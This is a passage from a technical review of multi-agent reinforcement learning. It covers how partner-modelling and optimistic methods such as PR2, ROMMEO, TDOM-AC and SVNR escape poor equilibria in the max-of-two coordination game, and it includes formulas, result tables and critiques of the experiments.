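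Researchers have tested three methods that model partners on the game: PR2 (probabilistic recursive reasoning, 2019), ROMMEO (regularized opponent model with maximum entropy objective, 2019) and TDOM-AC (multi-agent actor-critic with time dynamical opponent model, 2022). Zheng Tian led the work on ROMMEO, and Yuan Tian led the work on TDOM-AC.

### What each method assumes about the partner

*Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* changes one term in the multi-agent policy gradient. PR2 replaces the partner's policy π2(a2) with π2(a2 | a1), the partner's response to agent 1's action a1. The agents act simultaneously, so the partner can't really respond within a round. The prediction makes more sense as a guess about how the partner will adapt over many rounds. Agent 1 estimates the response from its own critic Q:

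ρ(a2 | a1) = exp(Q(a1, a2)) / ∫ exp(Q(a1, b)) db.

The formula gives higher-value responses a higher probability. Q estimates agent 1's reward, so PR2 assumes that the partner has the same reward and usually picks a response that earns a lot of it. The formula does not include the partner's past actions. PR2 draws responses from this distribution with the same kind of sampler as soft Q-learning.

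ROMMEO reverses the order. Agent 1 first draws a prediction a2 from its partner model ρ(a2), then draws its own action from a policy π(a1 | a2) that replies to the prediction. In a one-step game, the objective is

J = E[r(a1, a2) + αH(π(· | a2))] − KL(ρ ‖ P),

where P is the distribution of the partner's recorded actions.

- The expected reward moves both the reply and the prediction toward pairs of actions that score well.
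- The entropy H, weighted by the temperature α, keeps the replies varied, so that the agent goes on exploring.
- The KL divergence penalises predictions that stray from the partner's recorded behaviour.

Most partner models learn only from recorded actions. ROMMEO's model also learns from the reward, because its purpose is to predict the partner's *optimal* policy. Zheng Tian and colleagues derive the model that maximises J:

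ρ\*(a2) ∝ P(a2) × (∫ exp(r(a1, a2)/α) da1)^α.

At low temperatures, the factor after P(a2) is close to exp(B), where B is the highest reward agent 1 can get when its partner plays a2. The model therefore starts from the record of the partner's past actions and gives extra weight to actions with a high B.

In TDOM-AC, agent 1 assumes that its partner is a learner too, and that its policy improves a little at every step. Agent 1 imitates this improvement in its partner model, whose parameters are ψ:

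ψ ← ψ + η ∇ψ E[Q2(a1, a2)].

Here η is a step size, a2 comes from the partner model, a1 comes from agent 1's policy, and Q2 is the estimated value to the partner. Estimating Q2 requires knowing the partner's reward, which in a common-reward game is the same as agent 1's. Yuan Tian and colleagues tested an algorithm that adds an entropy bonus and takes a1 from the replay buffer instead. They switched to the buffer because the reward terms in their original objective cancel in a two-player game with opposed rewards, leaving only entropy to learn from.

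### How a prediction can help an agent across the valley

Suppose agent 1 believes, roughly as in PR2, that its partner will give the best reply to whatever agent 1 plays. The table compares the reward agent 1 expects with the reward it would get if its partner stayed at 0.

| Agent 1's action | Partner's best reply | Reward with that reply | Reward if the partner stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | 0 | −2.22 |
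| 0 | −5 | −2.22 | −4.44 |
| 1 | −5 | −3.20 | −5.42 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | −6.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −11.11 |

When the partner plays 0, action −5 is the best in the table and action 5 is the worst. If the agent believes the partner will make its best reply, this ranking reverses, because action 5 is worth 10 and action −5 is worth 0. An algorithm that compares actions across the whole range would then pick 5 straight away.

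A gradient learner doesn't make that comparison. When agent 1 plays 0, the predicted reply is −5, which puts the pair on the broad hill, where agent 1's slope is still −0.89. With exact gradients and no randomness, PR2 would therefore go from (0, 0) to the lower peak, like the other learners.

What the prediction changes is the size of the obstacle. On the real reward surface, both agents have to raise their actions by about 1.95 together, and the reward falls to −8.6 on the way. With a partner that always gives its best reply, agent 1 has to raise only its own action, past 1.32, and the expected reward falls no lower than −3.55. (PR2's predicted replies are random, which moves the tipping point slightly. With the formula above and the true rewards, most predicted replies fall on the narrow hill once a1 exceeds about 1.46.)

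Modest randomness is enough to cross this smaller valley. If agent 1 draws its actions from a normal distribution centred on 0 and expects a best reply to each, its average slope turns positive once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.1. If both agents draw their actions this way and neither predicts a reply, the slope is still about −0.3 at a standard deviation of 3.

All of this depends on an accurate critic. An agent can't expect a reward of 10 from (5, 5) until its critic has learned from joint actions on the narrow hill, so an optimistic agent still has to explore.

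TDOM-AC's update is only sometimes optimistic. If both agents play close to 0, the partner model correctly predicts that the partner will drift toward −5. But if agent 1's recorded actions are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the update moves the predicted action uphill on the partner's average reward against those actions, which peaks at about 4.1. The best reply to 4.1 is 5. As with an agent facing a random partner, a prediction that starts at 0 moves toward 4.1 only if it is spread out enough.

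### Why an unrestrained prediction can mislead

Zheng Tian and colleagues say they kept the KL term because, without it, agent 1 could train its partner model to predict a perfect teammate. The real partner has no access to agent 1's policy and may be learning something different, so the best reply to the predicted teammate can be a poor reply to the real one. In the max-of-two game, an agent that plays 5 because it predicts its partner will play 5 does badly if the partner actually plays 0.

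The KL term can provide very little restraint. Suppose the agents can play only −5 or 5, α is close to zero, and the partner has played 5 once in every 1,000 rounds. The best case is 10 when the partner plays 5 and 0 when it plays −5. The optimal model therefore multiplies the weight of 5 by exp(10), or about 22,000, and predicts 5 with a probability of 96 per cent, even though the partner has played it in only 0.1 per cent of rounds.

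The result depends on the units of reward, because the KL term in the objective has a fixed weight of 1. If the rewards were a tenth as large, as in the 2018 soft Q-learning experiment, the multiplier would be exp(1), or 2.7. From the same record, the model would then predict 5 with a probability of 0.27 per cent, almost the opposite of its original prediction. Scaling the rewards for a new task therefore also changes how optimistic ROMMEO is.

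Whether the optimistic prediction helps depends on the partner. If agent 1 responds to its 96 per cent prediction while its partner carries on as before, the average reward is about −8.5. If the partner has the same kind of model and also responds to its prediction, both agents play 5 in about 92 per cent of rounds, roughly as predicted, and the average reward is about 8.4.

If the partner has never played anything near 5, a model built on exact frequencies gives those actions zero probability, which stays zero under any multiplier. ROMMEO's version for continuous actions fits a smooth distribution to the partner's past actions. This reduces the problem, but the critic still lacks rewards for actions near 5.

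### The PR2 experiment

Wen and colleagues trained each pair of agents on the max-of-two game for 350 iterations of 25 steps. They compared PR2 with soft Q-learning, MADDPG and three versions of DDPG, the single-agent method behind MADDPG. The first version used plain independent learners. DDPG-OM added a model trained to predict the partner's most recent behaviour and passed the prediction to the critic. DDPG-SGA used symplectic gradient adjustment.

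The PR2 agents reached the higher peak. The baselines settled on the lower one, though soft Q-learning had a small chance of reaching the higher one. According to Wen and colleagues, once PR2's exploration finds the higher peak, the agents can leave the lower basin quickly by a direct route.

DDPG-OM is the most informative of the DDPG baselines because it modelled its partner and still failed. This is consistent with the point that an agent with a bad start can predict its partner accurately and still end up on the lower peak at −5. DDPG-SGA adds little because its correction is zero in a common-reward game, so it is effectively a second test of DDPG.

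The comparison between PR2 and MADDPG is better controlled than the one in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, because all the actor-critic methods, including PR2, used the same exploration noise of 0.1 during the first 1,000 steps. PR2's critic could hardly have learned the value of the narrow hill without data from it, and MADDPG probably collected similar data because it had the same noise. If so, better exploration doesn't explain PR2's advantage.

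As in the 2018 experiment, though, the units of the noise are unclear. Even if the noise applies to actions rescaled to between −1 and 1, which is the more generous reading, only about one joint action in 440 from (0, 0) would land on the narrow hill. That is two or three in the first 1,000 steps, so the result of any single run could have depended heavily on luck.

Wen and colleagues argue that PR2, unlike soft Q-learning, needs no carefully tuned cooling schedule, because each agent replies to a predicted response. However, their settings list the same annealing parameter for both methods. Neither 2019 paper reports soft Q-learning runs with different schedules, so neither gives measurements to support the claim that soft Q-learning is sensitive to cooling.

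PR2 also did well in a two-action game where the players' rewards differ and the only equilibrium is for each to mix its two actions equally. Ordinary gradient learners circled this equilibrium, while PR2's learners converged to it. This circling, called the rotation problem, doesn't occur in common-reward games, so the result is weak evidence about whether PR2 helps learners escape a lower peak.

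### The ROMMEO experiments

Zheng Tian and colleagues first tested a table-based version of ROMMEO on the climbing game, where (A, A) is worth 11 and independent learners usually settle on (B, B), worth 7. The optimal partner model should help a great deal here. If the partner has played A, B and C equally often, a learner that averages payoffs prefers C. At a low temperature, ROMMEO's formula instead uses the best payoff for each action, which is 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, and predicts A with 98 per cent probability.

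Over 100 episodes, ROMMEO was clearly more likely to converge to (A, A) than the baselines, which included joint action learners, PR2, and *frequency maximum Q*, which favours actions whose highest rewards have come up often. The researchers also ran ROMMEO with its partner model replaced by a record of how often the partner had chosen each action, which isolates the effect of the optimistic model.

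Early in training, both the agents and their partner models moved sharply away from A, because mismatches there carried a penalty of 30. In the run that the paper plots, each agent's model later settled on A before the partner itself did.

For the max-of-two game, the researchers used a neural-network version of ROMMEO and trained every method for 200 episodes of 25 steps. The baselines were PR2, soft Q-learning, MADDPG, DDPG and DDPG with a partner model. The paper describes the policies as starting at (0, 0). ROMMEO and PR2 both reached the higher peak, though PR2 needed many more steps. Most of the other baselines reached only the lower peak.

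As in the climbing game, the average prediction moved toward 5 before the average action did. Zheng Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that the model helps the agents "establish the trust" they need to coordinate. This order fits their explanation, but it would probably look much the same if the model contributed little. ROMMEO trains the model to increase the reward and the policy to respond to the model, so the model's predictions tend to move first by design. A stronger test would repeat the climbing game's ablation on the max-of-two game, replacing the optimistic model with recorded frequencies and changing nothing else. The closest baseline, DDPG with a partner model, doesn't isolate the model's effect because it also differs from ROMMEO in its policy and exploration.

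Exploration is a serious confounder here. According to the paper, PR2, MADDPG and both DDPG baselines need carefully tuned noise or a separate exploration stage because their policies are deterministic. ROMMEO has a random policy and explores without either. This is a practical advantage, but it means that a baseline's failure may reflect its noise setting more than its lack of optimism. The "many more steps" that PR2 took compared with ROMMEO may also partly reflect the exploration it needed.

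### The TDOM-AC comparison

Yuan Tian and colleagues reduced this difference in exploration by giving PR2 a random policy and an entropy bonus. They compared TDOM-AC with this modified PR2 and with ROMMEO. They took the training settings from soft actor-critic, a widely used single-agent method, without adapting them to the game.

TDOM-AC converged quickly and steadily to the higher peak. ROMMEO was also fast and stable in successful runs, but it failed for some random seeds, which lowered its average. The modified PR2 converged faster than the original, but its learning curve fluctuated considerably.

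| Method | Seconds per update | Relative to TDOM-AC |
|---|---|---|
| TDOM-AC | 0.068 | 1 |
| ROMMEO | 0.089 | 1.3 |
| PR2 | 0.436 | 6.4 |

Some of TDOM-AC's success may come from its temperature, which stayed at 1. If the researchers didn't rescale the rewards, an exact policy over joint actions at that temperature already has more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on the higher hill. The 2018 soft Q-learning experiment began at the equivalent of 10 and had to cool. TDOM-AC may therefore need no cooling schedule because it starts at a low temperature, provided that its early actions are varied enough to find the higher hill, which is narrow.

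The early joint actions may well have been varied, even with a policy centred on (0, 0). TDOM-AC, like soft actor-critic, draws a number from a normal distribution and squashes it to fit the allowed range. The paper doesn't give the initial spread, but if the distribution starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the squashing uses the usual tanh function scaled to ±10, about 22 per cent of joint actions land on the narrow hill. That is slightly more than uniform random play would produce. A policy centred in the lower peak's basin may therefore still take about a fifth of its actions outside it.

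Every method compared on this game used a partner model. The comparison can therefore rank three partner models under similar exploration, but it can't show whether a random policy at the same temperature would have succeeded without one.

### Later tests of PR2 and ROMMEO

The 2022 experiment in *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to filling that gap. The paper introduces R2G, in which a central network for each agent learns the best reply to the other's action. During training, agent 1 evaluates its own action together with the reply that agent 2's network produces. R2G uses the same idea as PR2 but doesn't assume that both agents have the same reward.

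The researchers tested seven methods on the rescaled game for 1,000 epochs of 100 steps, more than eleven times as many joint actions as in the original PR2 experiment. Only R2G and PR2 reached the higher peak. The other five ended at the lower peak, including MADDPG, independent soft actor-critic learners, and MASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic.

MASAC is the most useful comparison because it is effectively R2G without the predicted replies. Both methods had a centralised critic, a stochastic policy and automatically adjusted temperatures, but only R2G succeeded. This is the best evidence so far that predicting a good reply helps on this game, beyond the effects of entropy and exploration. The evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how many runs ended at each peak, but it only plots each method's path.

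In *Negotiated Reasoning*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) retested PR2 and ROMMEO on a three-agent version of the game. Both methods mostly failed once the higher peak was narrow enough. The researchers argue that such methods go wrong because an agent's model of its partners may not match what those partners do.

None of the original experiments with partner models reports a success rate either. Runs in this game usually end near a reward of 0 or 10, so an average curve describes a typical run badly. An average of 8, for example, would suggest that four runs in five found the higher peak. The number of runs also matters, because four successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, whereas 40 in 50 would narrow the range to about 66 to 90 per cent. Yuan Tian and colleagues say only that they averaged over "multiple random seeds". *Multiagent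 Soft Q-Learning* reports 36 successes in 50 runs, which is more informative than a curve that climbs to 10, though less impressive.

### What the convergence proofs cover

All three methods have some supporting theory, but none of it proves that the agents will reach (5, 5). PR2's convergence theorem applies only to games with a single equilibrium, and the max-of-two game has two.

ROMMEO's theorem allows several equilibria as long as there is only one global optimum. However, Zheng Tian and colleagues concede that it guarantees convergence to the best solution of ROMMEO's own objective, which may not be the optimum of the game. The theorem is also about learning Q, which is especially limiting in the max-of-two game. Because that game has only one step, differences in Q between joint actions are just differences in reward, and two agents could know Q perfectly and still disagree about which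 peak to play.

TDOM-AC's derivation assumes that an agent can get the same best value whatever its partner does. In the max-of-two game, the best value is 0 if the partner plays −5, −2.22 if it plays 0, and 10 if it plays 5. The derivation also takes the logarithm of Q, which is undefined for the negative rewards that cover about 92 per cent of the square. Adding a constant to every reward would make the logarithm defined, but the best value would still depend on the partner's action. The algorithm may still work well, but its success on this game doesn't follow from this derivation.

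Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* that PR2 has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium when neural networks represent the values and all agents update at once. They still use PR2 variants as learners.

### Partners that learn differently

The successful runs all used *self-play*, in which both agents learn with the same algorithm. Optimistic predictions are most likely to come true in this setting because each agent's partner is optimistic in the same way.

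Wen and colleagues also paired a PR2 agent with a partner that used a different algorithm. None of the four mixed pairs reached the higher peak. The pairs with a MADDPG or DDPG-OM partner converged to the lower peak, and those with a DDPG or soft Q-learning partner failed completely. The paper attributes these failures to the partners, which it classes as independent learners. But PR2's formula may also be at fault, because it predicts a good response to every action even if the partner never responded that way during training. A PR2 agent could therefore keep playing 5 against a partner that stays at −5.

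ROMMEO's KL penalty should make it more cautious with an unresponsive partner, at least if the rewards are small enough for the penalty to matter. Zheng Tian and colleagues left the study of partners that use other algorithms to future work.

PR2 also has trouble when agents have different rewards. *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests it in a game where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and its learning path was erratic. The researchers attribute this to PR2's assumption of a shared reward. A PR2 agent uses its own critic to predict its partner's actions, so it predicts that an adversary will cooperate.

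Even identical optimistic agents can fail to coordinate when two outcomes are equally good. According to the paper that introduces R2G, its agents may then settle on different outcomes, each expecting the other to follow. In the penalty game, for example, one agent could choose the first action and the other the third, and both would get the penalty. An agent that predicts a good reply knows that coordination is possible, but not which of the two outcomes its partner is aiming for. The max-of-two game doesn't have this problem because it has only one best joint action.

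### Results on other tasks

The same methods have had some success on the multi-agent particle environments, simple simulated tasks in which agents move around a plane. In cooperative navigation, three agents share a reward for covering three landmarks without colliding. Yuan Tian and colleagues found that TDOM-AC learned this task faster than ROMMEO and PR2, reached a higher reward, and predicted the other agents' actions more accurately. In predator and prey, three slow pursuers chase one faster prey. The researchers tested pursuers trained by each method against prey trained by each method, and TDOM-AC had the best average score in both roles.

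PR2's original results were more mixed. It beat the other tested methods in cooperative navigation, but it lost to MADDPG in the competitive tasks and did particularly badly in one that involves deceiving an adversary. Wen and colleagues suggest that MADDPG had an unfair advantage, because its centralised critic could use PR2's exact policies during training.

These results suggest that partner models remain useful when agents must move, react and handle changing states. They are weaker evidence that such models help agents escape a poor equilibrium. Cooperative navigation wasn't designed to have a broad low peak and a narrow high one, and an algorithm can score better on it by learning faster or predicting collisions better. Removing the predicted replies from R2G made it fail on the max-of-two game but lowered its performance only slightly in cooperative navigation, where using a second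 round of replies was worse than using none.

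## Experiments with three agents and negotiated actions

Partner models worked in some of these experiments and failed in others. Sheng and colleagues try to specify what a model has to get right, using definitions that apply while agents are still learning. They derive an algorithm from these definitions and test it on a three-agent version of the game.

### Errors in training and errors in acting

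In this framework, each agent has a partner model ρ and a policy π that selects actions based on the model's predictions. Together these form the agent's *perceived joint policy*, its belief about what the whole team will do. The target is π\*, the best maximum-entropy distribution over joint actions, as in soft Q-learning.

An agent suffers *perceived relative overgeneralization* if replacing its partner model with ρ\*, the partners' part of π\*, would let it get closer to the target:

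min KL(πρ ‖ π\*) > min KL(πρ\* ‖ π\*),

where each minimum is over the agent's own policy π. The policy can give a different reply to every predicted action, so the right-hand side is always zero and the left-hand side is KL(ρ ‖ ρ\*). The condition therefore holds whenever the partner model differs from the partners' *optimal* policy. An agent that correctly predicts a partner playing 0 in the max-of-two game has this problem, because the partner ought to be playing 5.

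*Executed relative overgeneralization* occurs when agents act, if one agent could raise the team's reward by seeing the others' actions before choosing its own, while the others keep to their policies.

Sheng and colleagues illustrate the two errors with games in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1. MADDPG tends to make the perceived error, because its replay buffer serves as a model of the partner. If the buffer contains B's two actions equally often, A can settle on a pair such as (1, 0) although another pair is better. One set of rewards with this effect is 10 for (0, 1), 5 for (1, 0), 0 for (1, 1) and −20 for (0, 0). Action 1 averages 2.5 for A and action 0 averages −5, so A plays 1. B's best reply is then 0, and neither agent can improve on 5 alone. (B's own average favours 1, its half of the best pair, so the failure also depends on A committing first.)

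Agents trained with multiagent soft Q-learning (MASQL) can execute mismatched actions because each agent draws its joint action separately. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and both agents learn to play each pair half the time. Half the rounds will then end in a mismatch, which an agent could avoid if it saw its partner's action first.

The 2023 preprint treats agents as free of relative overgeneralization if they do not make the executed error at convergence. The lower peak of the max-of-two game is a counterexample. If both agents always play −5, neither would change its action after seeing its partner's, because −5 is already the best reply. The 2025 version by Sheng and colleagues fixes this by requiring agents to avoid both errors.

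Agents avoid both if they satisfy *consistent reasoning*, which requires each agent's model of its partners to match their optimal policy during training and their actual behavior when acting. This condition nearly restates the definitions, so it doesn't explain how agents could meet it. They would need to know the optimal joint policy, which is what they are trying to learn, so the algorithm has to provide a way to meet the condition.

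### How the agents negotiate

*Stein variational negotiated reasoning* (SVNR) replaces each agent's private prediction with a list of proposals that all the agents revise. With three agents, it works as follows:

1. The agents start with a list of random candidate joint actions, called particles. Each candidate is a set of three numbers, one per agent.
2. In each round, every agent adjusts its own number in every candidate. It uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves candidates toward higher estimated value and pushes them away from one another.
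3. The adjustments follow a nested order. Agent 1 considers only its own number, agent 2 also takes agent 1's number into account, and agent 3 takes both of the others into account.
4. The rounds continue until the candidates stop moving. Sheng and colleagues call this state an agreement.
5. Each agent plays its part of the *same* candidate.

Between negotiations, a critic updates its estimates of the value of joint actions, and the temperature gradually falls.

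The order comes from the chain rule of probability:

π(a1, a2, a3) = π(a1) π(a2 | a1) π(a3 | a1, a2).

Any distribution over joint actions can be written this way, including those that separate policies can't produce. The order also makes a simultaneous choice something like a sequence of moves. Agent 1 can evaluate an action by how agents 2 and 3 reply to it, much as a PR2 agent does. A PR2 agent generates its partner's replies itself, but here they come from the candidates that the partners are revising.

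Running many rounds of negotiation before every action would be slow, so the practical version trains a neural network for each agent to replace the rounds. The network takes the agent's own random noise and the noise of the agents before it in the order, and outputs an action. At each update, the algorithm draws a batch of joint actions, calculates how one round of negotiation would move them, and changes the networks slightly so that their outputs move the same way. Over many updates, the networks learn to produce in one pass the actions that the rounds would have produced.

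As in soft Q-learning, samples on the broad hill still move toward the lower peak, so the method needs samples on both hills early in training. The temperature schedule helps by starting about 500 above its final value, and an exact policy at that starting temperature would be almost uniform. The excess falls below 1 after about 72 steps.

### Conditions of the convergence theorem

Sheng and colleagues prove that alternating between evaluating the joint policy and renegotiating it leads to the best joint policy. If the temperature then falls to zero and each agent plays its part of the same candidate, the team also avoids the executed error.

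The nested order is easy to arrange, at least with a few agents. The other conditions are harder to meet.

- **A finite number of actions.** The max-of-two game and its three-agent version have continuous actions. Stein variational gradient descent also needs them, because it differentiates the value with respect to the action. The proof and the algorithm are therefore an awkward fit. According to a summary of the 2026 version of the paper by Sheng and colleagues, the main proof still assumes discrete actions, but an appendix extends it.
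- **Negotiation that reaches the target distribution exactly.** A few dozen candidates can only approximate a continuous distribution. *ELBOing Stein* (2025) describes a known weakness of the method, which is that its samples spread out too little even in problems of moderate dimension. Three actions are far fewer dimensions than that, but the spread is what keeps some candidates on each hill.
- **Exact values for every joint action.** In a one-step game this is most of the problem. Once a critic knows the reward of every joint action, a central controller only has to look up the highest one.

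The neural networks satisfy none of these three conditions exactly. The theorem therefore gives only a reason to expect that the design could work, and the experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Max of Three

The test game, *Max of Three*, gives three agents actions between −10 and 10 and the shared reward r = max(g1, g2), where

- g1 = 0.8 [−((a1 + 5)/3)² − ((a2 + 5)/3)² − ((a3 − 3)/3)²]
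- g2 = 10 − ((a1 − 7)/s)² − ((a2 − 7)/s)² − ((a3 + 4)/s)².

The number in the game's name refers to its agents, and the game has two peaks. The lower peak, worth 0, is at (−5, −5, 3), and the higher peak, worth 10, is at (7, 7, −4). Sheng and colleagues set the width s to 3, 2 and 1.5. Even their narrowest hill is gentler than the narrow hill of the standard two-agent game, which corresponds to a width of 1.

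The preprint contradicts itself about which widths are harder. It says in one passage that a large s makes the executed error more likely, and in another that a small s makes the problem more severe. The geometry shows that a small s is harder.

The region where g2 exceeds g1 is now a ball instead of a disc. At a width of 1.5, its centre is (10, 10, −5.75) and its radius R is 11.55. The centre lies on an edge of the cube of possible joint actions, so the cube contains a quarter of the ball, minus a slice cut off at a3 = −10. The volume of that piece is

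(π/4) [R²(R + 4.25) − (R³ + 4.25³)/3] ≈ 1,232,

or 15 per cent of the cube's 8,000. Without the third agent's terms, the same coefficients give a quarter of a disc with a radius of 10.87, which covers 23 per cent of the square. The table repeats the calculation for the other widths. The lowest pass is the reward at the best point for crossing between the hills.

| Width s | Higher hill's share, three agents | Share without agent 3 | Reward at the lowest pass | Peak reached by exact gradient ascent from (0, 0, 0) |
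|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 54% | −4.4 | Higher |
| 2 | 25% | 32% | −8.5 | Lower |
| 1.5 | 15% | 23% | −11.5 | Lower |

Adding a third agent slightly reduces the share of the joint action space that lies on the higher hill when the two hills have similar widths, and reduces it much more when one is narrow. In the standard game, the share would fall from 21 to 11 per cent if the third agent's actions at the two peaks were also −5 and 5.

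The preprint repeats the claim that the gradient points to the lower peak in "almost all" of the joint-action space, which is a cube for three agents. This is wrong at a width of 3, where slightly more than half the cube leads to the higher peak. Even at a width of 1.5, only 85 per cent of the cube leads to the lower one.

The extra agent also makes a successful jump harder. Suppose the team is at the lower peak and agents 1 and 2 switch to 7 while agent 3 stays at 3. At a width of 3, the reward becomes 4.6, so two agents can raise the reward without the third. The reward falls to −2.3 at a width of 2 and to −11.8 at 1.5. At these two narrower widths, one or two agents can't beat the lower peak while the rest stay put, so all three have to move together.

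The game is still small enough to search at random if one searcher controls all three agents' actions. At a width of 1.5, about 4.6 per cent of uniformly random joint actions have a reward above 0, so 49 draws give a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

### Results

Sheng and colleagues compared SVNR with MADDPG, MASQL, PR2, ROMMEO and a form of lenient deep reinforcement learning, which ignores many of the low rewards an action receives early in training. They trained each method for 5,000 episodes with five random seeds. They set the learning rate, the number of particles and the temperature using an automatic search over 50 trials.

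The table gives the average reward in tests after training, which is the same in the 2023 and 2025 versions.

| Method | Width 3 | Width 2 | Width 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVNR | 9.60 ± 0.30 | 9.64 ± 0.17 | 9.71 ± 0.20 |
| Lenient learning | 9.54 ± 0.13 | 1.63 ± 2.51 | −0.07 ± 0.04 |
| MASQL | 8.92 ± 0.37 | −0.58 ± 0.24 | −0.34 ± 0.12 |
| ROMMEO | 6.14 ± 4.82 | 1.59 ± 5.03 | −0.59 ± 0.25 |
| PR2 | 4.76 ± 3.64 | −0.64 ± 0.45 | −0.29 ± 0.10 |
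| MADDPG | 2.08 ± 4.63 | −0.66 ± 0.67 | −0.64 ± 0.43 |

SVNR's averages are high enough that all five runs must have reached the higher peak at every width. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 per cent, but the same result at three widths makes a rate that low unlikely. None of the baselines got past the lower peak at a width of 1.5, so SVNR's advantage at that width is real.

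The results are much closer at a width of 3, where lenient learning nearly matched SVNR and MASQL was not far behind. MADDPG's average of 2.08 with a spread of 4.63 is about what one success in five would produce, although the preprint's discussion describes it as stuck at the lower peak at every width. ROMMEO's figures similarly suggest three successes at a width of 3 and one at a width of 2.

MADDPG's result at a width of 3 is odd, because at that width the exact gradient at (0, 0, 0) leads to the higher peak. Averaging over partners who play uniformly at random doesn't reverse that direction for any of the three agents. MADDPG's networks may have started away from (0, 0, 0), or its critic's early estimates may have been misleading. Five runs are also too few to rule out chance. If half of all starts led to the higher peak, five runs would still produce at most one success about 19 per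 cent of the time.

Sheng and colleagues also plotted the agents' joint actions during the first 3,000 steps at a width of 1.5. For the first 1,500, the SVNR agents played near the lower peak much of the time, so they didn't simply start in a better place. They then visited the higher peak more often while still trying other areas, and eventually converged to it. The baselines in the plot stayed near the lower peak.

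### Two equally good peaks

In a second setting, *Two Modalities*, both hills have a height of 10. The broad one still peaks at (−5, −5, 3), while the other has a width of 2 and peaks at (7, 7, −3). Sheng and colleagues kept the final temperature at 1 and sampled from each method's perceived joint policy after training. SVNR's samples covered both peaks, while each baseline's samples clustered around one.

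This tests the perceived error as the researchers define it, because the target distribution at that temperature has two peaks. An exact policy would place about 83 per cent of its probability on the broad hill and 17 per cent on the narrow one. The published plots show that SVNR found both hills, but they give no proportions to compare with these figures.

However, the result is only weak evidence of how well the agents cooperate. A team that settles on one of two equally good joint actions loses no reward and never mismatches, whereas agents that keep both must all pick the same one each time. If three agents chose separately between the peaks with probabilities of 83 and 17 per cent, they would disagree in about 43 per cent of rounds. Covering both peaks is mainly useful as a check that the sampler hasn't discarded a peak before the critic has learned its value.

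### Shared noise

SVNR's agents avoid such disagreements by sharing their random noise. During training and when the agents act, agent 2's network receives agent 1's noise, and agent 3's network receives the noise of agents 1 and 2. The 2025 algorithm keeps this arrangement.

Sharing information during training doesn't set SVNR apart, since MADDPG and MASQL also train with centralised critics. Sharing noise while acting does.

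An ablation suggests this difference matters a great deal. Sheng and colleagues tested SVNR-M, a version in which each agent's network received only its own noise. It did worse than SVNR at all three widths, and at width 1.5 it stayed in the suboptimal region. Another version, in which every agent received everyone's noise, reached the higher peak.

Shared noise probably helps while the agents are learning. Once they have found a single best joint action, they no longer need it, and each network can ignore the noise and output a constant. Before then, agent 3 can learn to play −4 when the others' noise leads them to play 7. If it can't see their noise, it can only learn one reply to everything they do, which means averaging over their behaviour again.

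The main comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of negotiation from that of shared randomness. A fairer test would have given MASQL's agents a common random draw too. They might still have failed to coordinate, because each agent has its own sampler and two samplers could turn the same draw into different joint actions. But the test would have shown how much of SVNR's lead depends on shared randomness, which its rivals could easily have had.

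Shared noise contains no information about the environment, so agents could agree on a random seed beforehand and generate the same numbers without exchanging messages. This may be why the summary of the 2026 version describes execution as communication-free. Agents that had no earlier contact, or that lost track of the sequence, couldn't match their numbers this way.

### More agents and other tasks

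The ablation gave the same ranking on *Particle Gather*, a task in which four agents move two particles on a plane. Each particle has one agent for horizontal movement and one for vertical. All four agents receive 5 if both particles reach a landmark together, −2 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. SVNR averaged 4.76 in tests. MADDPG and PR2 averaged 0.00, which is what agents earn by staying away from the landmark, and the other baselines averaged between −0.54 and −0.87. Particle Gather is closer to the max-of-two problem than cooperative navigation is, because arriving alone is penalized and staying away is safe.

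In the 2026 version, Sheng and colleagues added simulated robots controlled by several agents. Its summary lists an average return of 8,853 for SVNR on a two-agent running robot, compared with 8,662 for PR2 and 8,305 for ROMMEO. SVNR's lead is much smaller than in Max of Three, as expected for a task that wasn't designed around a poor equilibrium.

SVNR gets harder to use as teams grow, because the last agent in the order has to take every other agent into account. Sheng and colleagues suggest letting each agent negotiate with only a few others. But dropping links can break the nested order, and the convergence theorem would then no longer apply.

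## Optimistic and look-ahead learners on similar tasks

Researchers have tested many other remedies for poor coordination, but mostly on payoff tables, grid worlds, simulated robots and video-game battles, so the results are only indirect evidence about the max-of-two game. In the closest test, on the three-agent version, Sheng and colleagues found that lenient learning, an optimistic method, reliably reached the higher peak only when that peak was wide. Zhu and colleagues used a game with a narrow best region and a wide inferior one, but its surface isn't the larger of two quadratic hills. The formula for the max-of-two surface gives some idea of how the other methods would behave from (0, 0).

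### Lenient learning

An independent learner that plays A in the climbing game and receives −30 can't tell whether A is a poor action or its partner chose poorly. Optimistic learners therefore give low rewards less weight than high ones.

The simplest optimistic learner is *distributed Q-learning*, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. An agent raises its estimate for an action when the reward is higher than expected and never lowers it. In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so it prefers A. *Hysteretic Q-learning* (2007) also lowers its estimates, but with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them.

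*Lenient learning* starts out close to distributed Q-learning and gradually turns into ordinary averaging. Each action in each state has its own temperature T (unrelated to the weight on entropy), which sets the agent's leniency:

leniency = 1 − exp(−KT),

where K is a constant. When a reward falls short of the current estimate, the agent ignores it with this probability and otherwise learns from it as usual. T shrinks by a fixed factor with each try. If K is 2, T starts at 1 and the factor is 0.99, the agent ignores 86 per cent of low rewards at first, 52 per cent after 100 tries of that action and 1 per cent after 500.

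A lenient learner judges an action by what it can achieve with a good partner, much like the best-case bias in evolution. Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace leniency to Potter and De Jong's 1994 work on evolving populations. Panait and colleagues applied it to agents learning one-step games in 2006, and Wei and Luke extended it to games with changing states in 2016.

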